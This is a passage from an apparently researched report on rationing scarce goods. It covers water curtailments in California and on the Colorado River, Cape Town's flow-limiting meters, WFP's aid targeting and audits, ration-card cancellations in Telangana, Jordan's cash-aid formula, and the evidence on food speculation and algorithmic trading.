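Two agencies representing landowners in the Delta petitioned against the cuts of August 2022. The State Water Resources Control Board rejected every objection and gave its reasons in *Order WR 2023-0065-EXEC* (2023).

The agencies argued that the tide always brings water into the Delta's channels, so their landowners could never run out. The board answered that the water would be too salty for farming if upstream reservoirs did not release fresh water to hold back the sea. From August to October 2022, the reservoirs released about 475,000 acre-feet for this purpose (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The board has the better argument, since water can flow past a farm without its owner having a right to it.

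The agencies' complaint about the demand figures raises a harder issue. Two groups of senior users had their deliveries cut in 2022 under their contracts with the state and federal water projects, so they took less from the river. The spreadsheet still used their higher 2018 demand. In the four-right example, this is like entering 30 for A when A takes only 10. With the true figure, 15 units would be left for D.

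The board did this deliberately to keep the saved water in the system for salmon, salt control and drinking supplies, and the regulation openly required it. These are good reasons to save water, but as a result a column labelled "demand" contained a policy decision as well as data.

The agencies also wanted an individual hearing. The board replied that the law did not require one, and that it had held three public workshops and met the agencies' consultants. Users could therefore comment on the general method, but could not have their own case heard before they lost water.

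Writing the method into a regulation made it harder to challenge. The board treated criticism of the spreadsheet as criticism of the regulation, which people cannot challenge through a petition for reconsideration. Courts also defer more to regulations than to individual orders, and overturn a regulation only if it is arbitrary or no evidence supports it.

State law gives the board 90 days to answer a petition, after which users may go to court. The board answered this one in December 2023, fifteen months after it was filed. The curtailment orders had ended eight months earlier, so a ruling in the agencies' favour could not have given anyone water during the drought.

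### Late orders and small fines

Emergency regulations also take time. The board may adopt them only after a run of dry years or once the governor has declared a drought emergency. *Managing Water Scarcity* (Green Nylen, Owen and Harder, 2023), a study that the board helped to fund, found that conditions on the Shasta River in northern California warranted curtailment from April 2021, but the orders did not come until September.

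A correct order also needs enforcement. In August 2022, about 80 users who shared a 1912 water right took more than half of the Shasta's flow for over a week, violating a curtailment order. Board staff went to the site and told them to turn off their pumps, but had no power to shut them off themselves. The maximum fine was $4,000, or about $50 per user. Fines have since risen, and violators of the 2026 Scott River order face up to $10,000 a day.

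### A forecast that sets the cuts on the Colorado River

Enforcement is easier on the lower Colorado River, where the federal Bureau of Reclamation controls releases from the main dams. Each August its computer model, the 24-Month Study, projects how high Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, will stand at the start of January. Rules from 2007 and a drought agreement from 2019 convert that level into cuts for the following year. Some of the steps are:

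| Projected level (feet above sea level) | Arizona | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 512,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 592,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 1,040 to 1,045 | 640,000 | 27,000 | 200,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 720,000 | 30,000 | 350,000 |

The cuts are in acre-feet a year. Mexico takes cuts under separate agreements. In the first row, Arizona loses 18% of its yearly share and Nevada 7%. Arizona takes most of the cuts because it accepted a junior priority for its main canal in 1968, in return for federal approval of the project.

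With a trigger like this, everyone knows the consequences in advance, but a small difference in the forecast can have a large effect. Arizona loses another 80,000 acre-feet if the projection is 1,049 feet instead of 1,051.

The August forecasts have been fairly accurate, since the spring snowmelt is over by then and the bureau has planned most of its releases. In 2021 the model projected about 1,066 feet, and the lake ended the year at roughly that level. In 2023 it projected about 1,065 and the lake reached 1,068. Both errors were too small to change the tier. Forecasts made a year or two ahead are less reliable and have tended to be too high, partly because they relied on inflows from wetter decades.

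The most consequential adjustment was an accounting decision. In 2022 the bureau held back 480,000 acre-feet upstream in Lake Powell to protect Glen Canyon Dam. The model projected that Lake Mead would fall to about 1,041 feet, low enough to require cuts in California. The bureau then set the tier as if the held-back water were already in Lake Mead, at about 1,048 feet, so the rules required no cuts in California. This spared downstream states a penalty for a decision made to protect a dam. It also put the official level 7 feet above the projected level in a year when the lake was already dangerously low.

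### The rules after 2026

The 2007 rules for the Colorado River expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states on the river could not agree on new ones. Myskow (2026), in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, described the deadlock in June, during the river's worst water year on record. According to Gardner (2026), in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, the causes of the shortage include overuse, as well as thinner snowpack and greater evaporation in a warmer climate.

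On 21 August 2026, the Interior Department (2026) issued Colorado River operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028 and a ten-year framework for writing later ones. Lakes Powell and Mead had just hit record lows. The guidelines impose steep cuts on California, Arizona and Nevada but no mandatory cuts on Colorado, and opponents can now challenge them in court, according to KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026). In July, Snider's *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona* (2026) had raised the possibility of a legal fight.

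California's position has changed most. It has the largest share of the lower river and strong seniority, and the earlier shortage tiers had never forced it to give up water. Because the guidelines last only two years, the department can respond to a quickly changing river. But farmers deciding whether to plant an orchard have firm rules for only those two years, compared with almost twenty under the 2007 rules.

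### Limiting water at the tap

California and the Colorado River states ration water to farms, cities and whole states, while Cape Town rationed it to individual homes. As its reservoirs ran down in 2017 and 2018, the city fitted flow-limiting meters to households that used too much. It had already installed many in poor areas, often in return for cancelling water debts. Each meter lets through a set volume a day, commonly 350 litres, then closes a valve until the next morning.

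From February 2018 the city asked residents to use no more than 50 litres each a day. An allowance of 350 litres gives each person 88 litres in a household of four, 50 in a household of seven and 35 in a household of ten. In the household of ten, the device therefore closes before people reach the citywide limit. Large families could ask for more, but they had to know they could and prove how many people lived there. That is difficult for a poor household whose tap also serves tenants in backyard rooms.

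Leaks made matters worse. A toilet that leaks 10 litres an hour wastes 240 litres a day, which leaves 110 for the whole family. A household that can't afford a plumber may run out of water every afternoon. Residents also complained of faulty valves, and the city later moved back towards ordinary meters.

The city also lowered the pressure in its pipes, which slows leaks as well as taps and so saves some water without anyone having to use less. The city estimated that this saved roughly 50 million litres a day. If meters had cut 20,000 homes from 1,000 litres a day to 350, they would have saved 13 million. Total use fell from about 1.2 billion litres a day in 2015 to about 500 million in early 2018, but higher prices, restrictions and public warnings that the taps would run dry all contributed, so it is hard to say how much the meters achieved.

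Low water pressure affects households unequally. Homes on hills and upper floors lose water first, while a family with a storage tank and a pump may hardly notice. Tehran had the same problem in November 2025, when officials cut the pressure at night and advised residents to install tanks, which helped only those who could afford them. Tehran's public records are not detailed enough to show which districts lost the most water.

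### Where machine learning comes in

None of these systems used machine learning to decide who went without water, though utilities use it to predict demand, find leaks and schedule pumps.

Researchers have tested learned reservoir controllers on balancing flood protection, hydropower and irrigation over many simulated years. There appears to be no published case of such a controller rationing water in a real shortage.

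Severe droughts are rare, so a controller has few real examples to learn from, and a reservoir that it empties by mistake may take years to refill. The law is another obstacle to using such a controller. California's prosecutors lost in 2016 because they could not defend a fairly simple water balance, and a neural network would be harder to explain to a hearing officer. A learned forecast of inflow is easier to accept, because staff can later compare it with the river's actual flow and a published rule can still determine the cuts.

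### Older rights or greater need

California and the Colorado River states start from prior entitlement, while Cape Town's allowance is a rough attempt to meet need. Supporters of prior entitlement argue that people built canals, orchards and towns believing their rights would hold. The date of a right is also easier to establish than a need, and officials do not have to judge whether almonds matter more than lettuce. If a city needs water more than a senior farmer does, it can pay the farmer to leave a field dry.

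Critics reply that the date of a claim is no guide to the harm a cut would do. A farm may keep watering a low-value crop because someone filed a claim in 1880, while a newer town goes short. Many early claims also date from a time when settlers were taking land from Native Americans. Yet seniority can favour tribes too, because US law often dates their rights from the creation of their reservation or earlier. Some tribes, however, have yet to settle how much water they are owed, or lack the pipes to use it. *What the new rules for a shrinking Colorado River mean* (Bitsóí, 2026) reports that the basin's thirty tribes are in very different positions under the new rules.

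Allocating water by need also has problems. An agency must know who lives where and what they use water for, and Cape Town's standard allowance shows that guessing can go wrong. If a larger stated need brings more water, users have a reason to exaggerate. A farm that invested in saving water could also receive less than a wasteful neighbour.

The two ideas conflict least over basic needs. California's exceptions for minimum health and safety used so little water that staff left them out of the calculation. Guaranteeing water for drinking and washing therefore takes almost none from senior rights holders, and most of the dispute is about water for crops, lawns and growing cities.

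## What audits and investigations of food programmes found

Most of the evidence about mistakes in food programmes comes from evaluators, auditors, journalists and campaigners, because families that lose their rations usually can't pay lawyers to contest the decision, as an irrigation district can when its water is cut. Courts have rarely intervened, though one ordered officials in the Indian state of Telangana to recheck cancelled ration cards.

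### The 2026 evaluation of the World Food Programme

WFP hired the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, to examine how it chooses recipients, according to GPPi's *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment*. The evaluation, WFP (2026), covers January 2019 to May 2025. The evaluators interviewed 301 people, held focus groups with 423 members of affected communities and surveyed 91 staff from 52 country offices. They visited the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Jordan, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and South Sudan, and studied the Dominican Republic and Haiti remotely.

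Between 2019 and 2025, the number of people facing acute food insecurity in countries where WFP works rose from 135 million to 319 million. Donor funding fell from 64% to 23% of the world's humanitarian needs, according to WFP.

The evaluators concluded that WFP's methods mostly suited local conditions and that its food mostly went to hungry people. The main exception was Nigeria, where people who had fled to camps five to ten years earlier still qualified because they were displaced, regardless of how much they had to eat. The evaluators based their overall conclusion largely on interviews and documents, because WFP had few figures on how often it chose the wrong people.

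### Counting the people left out

In South Sudan, only 2% of the households that WFP chose in 2023 had enough food when the aid began. In several parts of the DRC, the figure was between 1% and 12%. These inclusion errors are low, but a survey of recipients cannot measure exclusion errors. Suppose an agency helps 1,000 households and 980 of them are hungry. A survey of those households would give the same result whether the area had 2,000 hungry households or 10,000, but the agency would have missed 51% of them in the first case and 90% in the second.

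Of the seven countries, only Jordan regularly surveyed both recipients and people who received nothing. The results were still ambiguous, because a recipient who eats well may not have needed the aid or may be eating well because of it. When WFP asked recipients in Haiti about the recipient list, 1.9% said it included undeserving people, while 23.5% knew of vulnerable people it had left out. The first figure is probably too low, since recipients have little reason to report a neighbour who should not be on the list.

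About 39% of the country offices surveyed said they regularly measured errors, but the evaluators could not obtain their data. Nigeria's office had surveyed people outside its programme but never calculated an error rate from the results. Offices that already have such survey results could calculate the rate without collecting more data.

The evaluators also found that offices often used standard signs of vulnerability without checking whether those signs were linked to hunger locally. In Nigeria, WFP counted the second and third wives of polygamous men as women heading their own households, which made them highly vulnerable under its criteria regardless of the family's overall wealth. Some wives received food and others did not, which caused quarrels within families. A study of a refugee camp in Kenya found that households with disabled or elderly members were, on many measures, better off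 than average.

### What hunger maps hide

WFP usually picks areas before it picks households. Its main guide is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which sorts areas into five phases of hunger. Phase 3 is a crisis, phase 4 an emergency and phase 5 a catastrophe or famine. Analysts normally place an area in the worst phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached or passed.

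In an invented example, 25% of the 100,000 people in one district are in phase 3 or worse, so the map shows the district in phase 3. In a second district, 15% of the 400,000 people are also in phase 3 or worse, but the map shows that district in phase 2. An agency that works only in phase 3 areas can reach the 25,000 hungry people in the first district but none of the 60,000 in the second.

In early 2025, more than 4 million people in phase 3 and 150,000 in phase 4 in the DRC lived in areas that were rated below phase 3 on the map. The problem gets worse when money runs short and WFP limits itself to phase 4 areas, because about 60% of people in phase 4 live in areas rated phase 3 overall.

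WFP can reasonably focus on areas where hunger is concentrated, since finding scattered households costs more, but the maps it uses could be more detailed. In Afghanistan, where the official map classifies whole provinces, WFP built its own system that scores more than 3,000 clusters of villages and updates the scores every quarter. This system needs many skilled staff, and donors still expect WFP to use the official classification. Politics can also distort the official maps. Nigeria's maps leave out areas outside government control, where need may be greatest.

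### Why complaints rarely change the list

Country offices fix the number of recipients early, then buy the food and sign contracts with the charities that distribute it. Many keep no spare places, so a family with a valid complaint has to wait for the next round, which in the DRC typically starts six months later.

In Haiti, WFP's partners had to register at least 125% of the planned number of households and then remove the extra 25%, whatever their checks found. If the plan was for 1,000 households, they had to list 1,250 and remove 250, even if all 1,250 qualified. Under this rule, an appeal could succeed only if another household lost its place.

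WFP changed its method for choosing refugees in Jordan in 2023, and some families got back on the list by appealing. After another round of cuts in 2024, WFP no longer had room to add families back. It also reversed very few of its decisions in the Lebanese trial.

Complaints also get lost. Many offices record them in one computer system and keep the list of recipients in a separate, unlinked one. People often complain instead to local leaders, who may have helped draw up the list. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) describes large backlogs of complaints, unclear responsibility for cases and poor records, particularly in six countries including Haiti, Sudan and Yemen.

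A fall in complaints is therefore weak evidence that a list has improved. In the DRC, complaints about exclusion fell from 21.8% of all feedback in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. The evaluators credit a new method that surveys every household in the chosen areas. They may be right, but people may also stop complaining when they learn that it achieves nothing.

### Thin rations for many or full rations for few

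More than 90% of WFP's general in-kind food rations were nutritionally inadequate in 2023. In 2024 the share fell to 80% and people received slightly more food per day, but they received it for fewer days, so the total per person over the year continued to fall.

When money runs short, an agency can shrink the ration, shorten the period of aid or drop people from the list. WFP has usually chosen to shrink the ration, though it has often also dropped some people. Communities and local authorities tend to prefer giving everybody a little, because it causes less conflict. WFP and its donors also like to report that they reached large numbers of people.

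The better choice depends on how much food people can find for themselves. Suppose 1,000 people each need 2,100 kilocalories a day and the agency has 500 full rations.

| Food people find themselves | Half rations for all 1,000 | Full rations for 500, nothing for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 kilocalories a day | Everyone has 1,950 | 500 have 3,000, 500 have 900 |
| None | Everyone has 1,050 | 500 have 2,100, 500 have none |

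In the first row, half rations are clearly better. In the second, equal shares leave everyone starving slowly, while giving full rations to half the people keeps them healthy but abandons the rest. Applying leximin to calories would lead to equal shares in both rows. If it were applied to people's chances of surviving several months, the result would depend on how those chances change with the ration.

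WFP's recent guidance advises against giving people less than 70% of their daily needs, taking into account what families can provide themselves. At that minimum, the agency could divide 500 full rations among 714 people.

The evidence mostly supports giving fewer people more aid each. After WFP reduced cash payments to refugees in Jordan, the share of recipients outside camps who were severely short of food rose from about 3% to more than 20%. When it later dropped households with good job prospects instead, hunger among those households did not rise significantly. In South Sudan, WFP halved many rations in 2021, and the share of assisted refugee households with an acceptable diet fell from 63% in 2020 to 21% in 2022.

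These are comparisons over time, so prices and conflict may explain part of the change. The Jordanian case also depends on WFP having correctly identified who could find work. An agency that drops people because of a poor estimate may do more harm than one that cuts everyone's ration a little. Households chosen for full rations don't always keep all the food. In South Sudan, recipients shared it with people who had none.

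South Sudan adopted a compromise in 2024. The worst-affected areas got 70% rations for eight months, the next group got 50% rations for six months, and the third group got 50% rations for five months. These equal 5.6, 3 and 2.5 months of full rations respectively. Even the first group had to find more than half of its food for the year elsewhere.

### What WFP agreed to change

The evaluators made four recommendations with thirteen parts. WFP accepted all but one part in full in its *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026).

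| Recommendation | WFP's response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum levels of emergency aid | Agreed: guidance with standards and benchmarks | June 2026 |
| Keep enough specialist staff | Agreed: targeting officers in Rome and regional offices | September 2026 |
| Require offices to measure both kinds of error | Agreed: technical guidance and a framework for correcting faults | September 2026 |
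| Tell people the criteria and how long aid will last | Agreed: training, support and checks | December 2026 |
| Turn complaint channels into working appeals | Partly agreed: guidance on appeals and on flexible planning | June 2026 |
| Connect data systems | Agreed: automatic transfer of selected names to registration | December 2026 |

WFP argued that a complaint channel can receive an appeal but cannot itself change the list of recipients. This is true, because the people who answer the phone do not control the budget. The more important promise is to plan for enough flexibility to add people whose appeals succeed.

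An office that holds back 500 of its 10,000 places makes 500 families wait while it hears appeals. The delay may be short, because the office can release the unused places afterwards. WFP's parcel programme for Lebanese citizens added households after appeals, which shows that an office can do so when it has the money.

Some of the agreed actions are weaker than the recommendations. The evaluators wanted WFP to require every office to measure errors, but WFP agreed to issue guidance instead. WFP also promised adequate specialist staff for 2026, although it said it was due to abolish several targeting adviser posts and close a joint targeting hub with UNHCR that year.

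### What the internal auditors had already found

WFP's internal auditors had reported the same gap six years earlier. WFP (2020) rated the agency's targeting "major improvement needed", the second-lowest rating. Only one office in the sampled countries checked both people who received aid and people who did not. WFP's main directive on targeting dated from 2006, and the headquarters unit that supported targeting worldwide had two professional staff.

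The audit also found that, in one country, WFP had not verified the government's list of schools to receive meals. Auditors visited and found that food was going to schools that were not operating.

Management agreed to have a plan for monitoring targeting by the end of 2020. The evaluators acknowledge that WFP improved its rules and guidance after the audit, but most offices still could not say how many needy people they missed. A WFP review had identified the same problem in 2006. In 2021 the agency's external auditor added that WFP did not treat inclusion errors and the quality of recipient data as a full strategic risk (WFP, 2021).

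### Tracking food after the diversion in Ethiopia

Selecting the right households does not help if the food is diverted before it reaches them. In June 2023, WFP suspended its aid throughout Ethiopia after allegations of diversion, and found systematic gaps in its controls. It then extended SCOPE, its digital registration system, to track food from the warehouse to the recipient.

WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) describes how food is allocated through SCOPE, a process that does not require machine learning. Staff set up a distribution plan, and the software calculates each household's entitlement from its registered size, the food basket and the number of days. Staff can approve the resulting list only if there is enough food at the distribution point. Recipients prove their identity, often biometrically, and a handheld device records the collection.

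The auditors gave no overall rating because WFP was still building parts of the system, but they identified three high-priority problems. WFP had designed the software in a hurry for Ethiopia, without a headquarters committee to settle what other countries needed. Its systems used different names and maps for the same distribution points. WFP had also not defined household-level reconciliation, which means comparing what a family should have received with what it got.

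The original design also did not properly allow for programmes that cap the ration for large families. If each person gets 15 kilograms a month and the cap is five people, a family of eight should receive 75 kilograms, but a calculation from family size alone gives 120. The distribution point may then run out before the last families arrive, or the records may show food that nobody received. WFP's technology staff told the auditors that they had since added a feature for such caps.

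The software's lists did not show how much of each food each household actually received. The fingerprint checks in Jharkhand had a similar weakness. WFP could compare planned and collected food for each household only after a distribution, in a separate system that cost country offices extra.

By mid-2025 WFP had finished the rollout in Ethiopia and was continuing it in 17 other countries. The auditors set 2026 deadlines for the repairs. They did not test whether the system had reduced theft, which would require comparing losses before and after the rollout, or between places with and without the system.

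The Inspector General's office also audited WFP's data platforms in 2025. WFP said it still had to assess the privacy risks of SCOPE and finish its guidance on what counts as high-risk use of personal data. The published summary contains no finding about WFP's work with Palantir, a US data-analysis company.

### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

In Telangana, software affected who could keep a ration card. The state's Samagra Vedika system links records from many government departments to build a profile of each resident. Officials used it to look for cardholders who seemed too well off for subsidised food, for example because they owned a car.

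The departments' records have no reliable common number for every person, so the software has to work out which entries belong together. Record linkage of this kind usually takes four steps:

1. Put names, addresses and dates into a standard form, so that "Md." and "Mohammed" look the same.
2. Select pairs of records that might match, for example those from the same district.
3. Score each pair by how closely the names, relatives, addresses and other details agree.
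4. Treat the pair as one person if the score is above a threshold.

The scoring can use fixed weights or machine learning. According to public accounts, Samagra Vedika uses machine learning, but the state has not released the code, so outsiders cannot check how much of the matching is done by machine learning.

False matches arise because different people share names, clerks spell the same name in several ways in English, and addresses in poor districts are often vague. Raising the matching threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones. Even a tiny error rate produces many false matches when there are many pairs. Comparing a million cardholders with 200,000 car owners involves 200 billion possible pairs, so one false match in ten million pairs would produce 20,000 false matches. If the software also correctly flags 30,000 cardholders who own cars, and each false match affects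 a different person, then 40% of the people flagged are innocent.

Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of journalists, described one such case in 2024. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her subsidised food because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials believed the record over the family, though a visit to their home could have quickly settled the question.

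The journalists reported that Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. The software did not cause all of these cancellations, since cards also lapse when people die, move or hold duplicates. In April 2022, after a petition by the activist S.Q. Masood, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to carry out field checks of the cards cancelled since 2016.

The state received about 492,000 applications for review. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and found 15,471 of the applicants eligible, or 7.5%. At least 15,471 families had therefore wrongly gone without a card, but the 7.5% is not the software's error rate. Families whose cards were rightly cancelled had less reason to apply, which pushes the percentage up. Other families had moved away, never heard of the review or given up, so the figures leave them out. The state also did not report separately on the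 cards it had cancelled because of a match.

The 7.5% also cannot be compared with the nearly 88% figure for cancelled cards in Jharkhand, because researchers there checked whether the household existed, while officials in Telangana checked whether it qualified for a card.

### Jordan's formula for cash aid

Jordan's Takaful programme gives cash to poor citizens and is separate from WFP's aid to refugees there. The government's National Aid Fund runs it with financing from the World Bank. The programme first excludes some families, such as those with a car less than five years old. A formula then ranks the rest by 57 indicators of their wealth and living conditions, and the budget determines how far down the ranking the money goes.

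Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, investigated the programme in 2023 and interviewed 70 people. It objected that many of the indicators are poor signs of wealth. One family needed its old car to fetch water and firewood but often could not afford fuel. High electricity use may come from an old refrigerator or a badly insulated home. Some applicants said they had altered their figures because they were expected to report income that matched their spending, but they were living on debt.

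Another objection is that the programme treats some families unequally. It counts only Jordanian members when it calculates a household's size, and Jordanian women married to foreigners cannot pass their citizenship to their children, so their families can receive less money than others of the same size. Better data would not correct this because the fault is in the rule.

The World Bank defended targeting as a way to direct limited money to the poorest and as a step towards broader social protection. The National Aid Fund confirmed that it used 57 indicators with different weights, but did not disclose the full list or the weights. Secrecy makes it harder for applicants to hide whatever counts against them, but it also prevents a refused family from knowing whether an old car was the reason or hardly mattered.

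Human Rights Watch's interviews show how the formula can go wrong, but not how often, because the group did not interview a random sample. The World Bank's general case for targeting doesn't show how often this happens either, but a survey of refused applicants would. WFP used a similar formula in its refugee programme in Jordan. It learned from monitoring and community consultations that the formula was leaving out needy families, and added rules to bring some of them back.

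Human Rights Watch would prefer benefits that do not depend on a poverty score, such as a payment for every child. This would remove most of the ranking errors but, as with thin rations, each family could receive too little. A budget that gives 100,000 poor families $1,000 each would give a million families only $100 each. To avoid this, the government would have to spend more or recover some of the money from richer families through taxes.

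### Who could start an investigation

| Investigation | Who could start it | What it could examine | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFP evaluation | WFP | Methods and opinions in seven countries | Exclusion errors that offices had not measured |
| WFP internal audits | Inspector General, under a plan approved by the executive director | Internal records, software and controls | How many needy people WFP left out |
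| Telangana's card review | A petitioner, through the Supreme Court | Individual cancelled cards | The software's error rate |
| Human Rights Watch in Jordan | The group itself | Families' experiences and the known rules | The weights and the number of mistakes |

Internal auditors had the best access to software, but WFP's management has some influence over what they examine. In 2025 the Inspector General postponed one audit at management's request, to avoid disrupting staff cuts, and dropped five other planned audits. Budget cuts froze 11 of the Inspector General's 92 posts. At the current pace, WFP estimates that auditors will return to a high-risk operation every 3.1 years and a low-risk one every 13.7 years, by which time the operation may have replaced its method of choosing recipients several times.

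Outsiders could act without the agency's permission but saw much less of the system. Telangana refused to give journalists the source code, and Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit the software but did not get the access it needed. The Supreme Court could make officials revisit individual decisions, a power that evaluators and campaign groups lack. It did so only after an activist petitioned it, years after the first families had lost their cards.

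## What market data show about trading algorithms and scarcity

A market can divide a scarce good without the list of poor people that a food agency needs. The price rises until buyers want no more than there is, and the higher price gives sellers a reason to bring in more. However, the buyers who drop out include people who need the good badly but cannot pay, as well as people who do not need it much.

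### When price reaches the people who need a good most

Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective* (1977), worked out when a price does better than equal rations. In his model, each person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

units at price p. The number ε measures how much more or less than average the person needs. The number λ measures how much an extra dollar matters to them, so it is high for poor people. A and B are the same for everyone, ε averages zero and λ averages one. The ideal division gives people what they would buy if all had the same income, which is the average supply plus ε.

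Weitzman measures each method's error as the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal. Equal rations ignore differences in need, so their error is the variance of ε. A price responds to need but also to income, and its error is B²p² times the variance of λ. The price therefore does better when needs differ widely and incomes do not, and rations do better in the opposite case.

The formula also includes the price, so income matters more as the good gets scarcer. In an invented example, A is 12, B is 1, λ is 1.5 for poor households and 0.5 for rich ones, and ε is 2 for high need and −2 for low need. A mild shortage leaves 10 units per household at a price of $2, and a severe one leaves 6 units at $6.

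| Household | Mild: ideal | Mild: price | Mild: ration | Severe: ideal | Severe: price | Severe: ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, high need | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Rich, high need | 12 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Average squared gap | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Allocation by price works better than the alternative in the mild shortage but worse in the severe one, where a poor household with high need gets less than a rich household with low need.

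In the model, supply is fixed, so a high price cannot attract more of the good. Weitzman also leaves out what happens to the revenue, although he warns that this might matter more than anything else. If the town in the example divided its revenue from the severe shortage equally among households, each would receive $36. The poor household with high need spent $30, so it would end up $6 ahead in cash but still 3 units short.

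Real food and energy markets add traders who never use the good, and many of them trade by software. Critics blame them for high prices, but the complaint usually merges three separate claims:

- Financial speculation raised food prices.
- Automated trading makes prices jump more, or leaves fewer people willing to trade in a crisis.
- Learning algorithms come to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

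### Speculation and food prices

A futures contract sets a price now for goods to be delivered later. Farmers and millers use futures to protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use them to bet on those changes. In the 2000s, investment funds that track commodity indices bought large amounts of farm futures. Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told the US Senate in 2008 that this buying had driven up food prices.

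Speculation can raise bread prices only if higher futures prices raise the price of physical grain, usually through storage. If wheat for December delivery is expensive, a merchant can buy wheat now, agree to sell it in December at the higher price, and store it until then, which takes grain off today's market. If this had happened in 2007 and 2008, grain stocks should have grown, but they were low. Those who blame speculation reply that stocks on farms and in government stores are hard to count, and that grain sellers may set their prices by copying the futures price.

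Irwin and Sanders (2010) tested the claim for the OECD with US data on index funds' positions from 2006 to 2009. Changes in those positions did not help predict later changes in farm prices, and the funds had built up much of their grain position before the spike. Hamilton and Wu (2015) studied twelve farm contracts using later data that cover the 2010 to 2011 spike, and also found no predictive effect.

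These tests could miss an effect that happens within a day. Henderson, Pearson and Wang (2015) looked for one by studying commodity-linked notes, which banks sell to investors and then hedge by buying futures. The hedging was unrelated to news about supply, yet it moved futures prices on the day, typically by less than 1%. This is good evidence that financial buying can move a price, but the effect was much smaller than the rise in grain prices during the food crises, when they roughly doubled. Many of the notes were also linked to oil or metals rather than grain.

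Lagi and colleagues (2015) provide the strongest estimate that speculation raised food prices. They attribute the price peaks of 2007 to 2008 and 2010 to 2011 to speculators, and the slower underlying rise to ethanol production. Their model fits world food prices closely, but they infer speculation from past food prices and the prices of shares, bonds and oil rather than from traders' holdings. Anything else that pushes prices up and then down could therefore look like speculation.

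Chicago wheat prices rose by about half in the two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and had lost the whole gain by summer. Kornher, von Braun and Algieri (2022) saw signs of excessive speculation. The war between two of the largest exporters also gave traders a strong reason to buy wheat, and researchers have not convincingly separated the effect of speculation from that of the war.

Commercial firms held nearly 57% of open positions in Paris wheat futures, the European benchmark, on an average day from 2018 to 2021, according to the French regulator AMF. Investment funds sometimes bet on falling prices. On 24 January 2025, they held contracts to buy 146,945 lots of Paris wheat and to sell 295,227, according to Euronext (2025), which runs the exchange. At 50 tonnes a lot, their contracts to sell exceeded their contracts to buy by 7.4 million tonnes. If fund positions move prices,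 these would have lowered the price of wheat.

Financial buying therefore appears to have a small, short-lived effect on futures prices, but the evidence does not support the claim that speculators caused most of the increase in any of the three food price spikes.

### Automated trading and unstable prices

Software now places most orders in many of these markets. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, examined eight groups of contracts in a 2019 report, including grains, oilseeds and energy. Gizmodo reported that livestock was the only group with less than 70% automated trading.

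*REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, reports that automated systems' share of trading volume on EPEX, a large European power exchange, rose from 44% in 2020 to 70% in 2024. Transactions in European wholesale energy rose from one million a day in 2015 to over 30 million a day in 2025. Traders also send more orders for each completed trade, and this ratio has grown exponentially for Dutch month-ahead gas.

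The Dutch competition authority (ACM) surveyed energy traders for a 2024 study, summarised in *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*. Most of their algorithms followed rules whose settings the traders chose themselves, although self-learning algorithms were slowly spreading. Algorithmic trading has grown partly because wind and solar power is harder to predict, which forces traders to adjust at the last minute.

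Gas price volatility since 2022 has followed wars and supply rather than the spread of trading algorithms. The benchmark price at the TTF, the Dutch gas hub, went above €300 per megawatt-hour in 2022, when Russia cut supplies. From July 2025 to February 2026 it stayed between about €31 and €36, the calmest period since that crisis, according to the European Commission's *Ensuring well-functioning gas markets* (2026). By then algorithmic trading was the main form of trading in key gas benchmarks. When conflict in the Gulf closed the Strait of Hormuz later in 2026, the price rose by as much as 42%. This comparison over time cannot show whether algorithms made the jumps somewhat larger.

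Markets did become thin in 2022, meaning that it was hard to buy or sell much without moving the price. The Commission's data suggest another cause, which is that traders left when they could not fund margin, the cash deposit that exchanges require and that grows with the price. They came back as prices and deposits fell. In the 2026 crisis, trading in energy futures rose sharply in the first quarter, according to FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade body. FIA's *Trends in ETD Trading* (2026) shows that crude oil trading then subsided but gas trading stayed high. Such heavy trading makes it unlikely that traders fled, though it does not prove that a large order would have found a buyer at a fair price.

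*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) summarises studies of financial markets in general, which found that high-frequency traders often reduce volatility over short periods but may increase it over longer ones. Many algorithms react to the same information in the same way, so they can all sell at once. In the 2010 "flash crash" of US share prices, algorithms worsened the fall but did not start it.

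A single faulty program can also cause large losses. In August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital mistakenly placed about $7 billion of share orders in less than an hour and lost $460 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*. The program did not use AI. A similar fault in a grain market could briefly distort the prices that farmers and importers rely on, but it would not change how much grain there is.

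Better evidence should come from October 2027, when European traders must start reporting which algorithm placed each order. Regulators could then compare how algorithms and people behave in the same hour of scarcity. At present they cannot reliably count the traders who use algorithms. Only 671 of 21,169 registered energy traders had declared that they do, which ACER finds hard to reconcile with what it sees in the market. At an ACER workshop in June 2026, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including AI (ACER, 2026).

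### Learning algorithms that avoid competing

Two sellers who compete hard earn little. If they secretly agree on a high price, they break the law. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether simple learning programs would reach a high price by themselves. They simulated two sellers, each run by a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a table of scores and improves it by trial and error:

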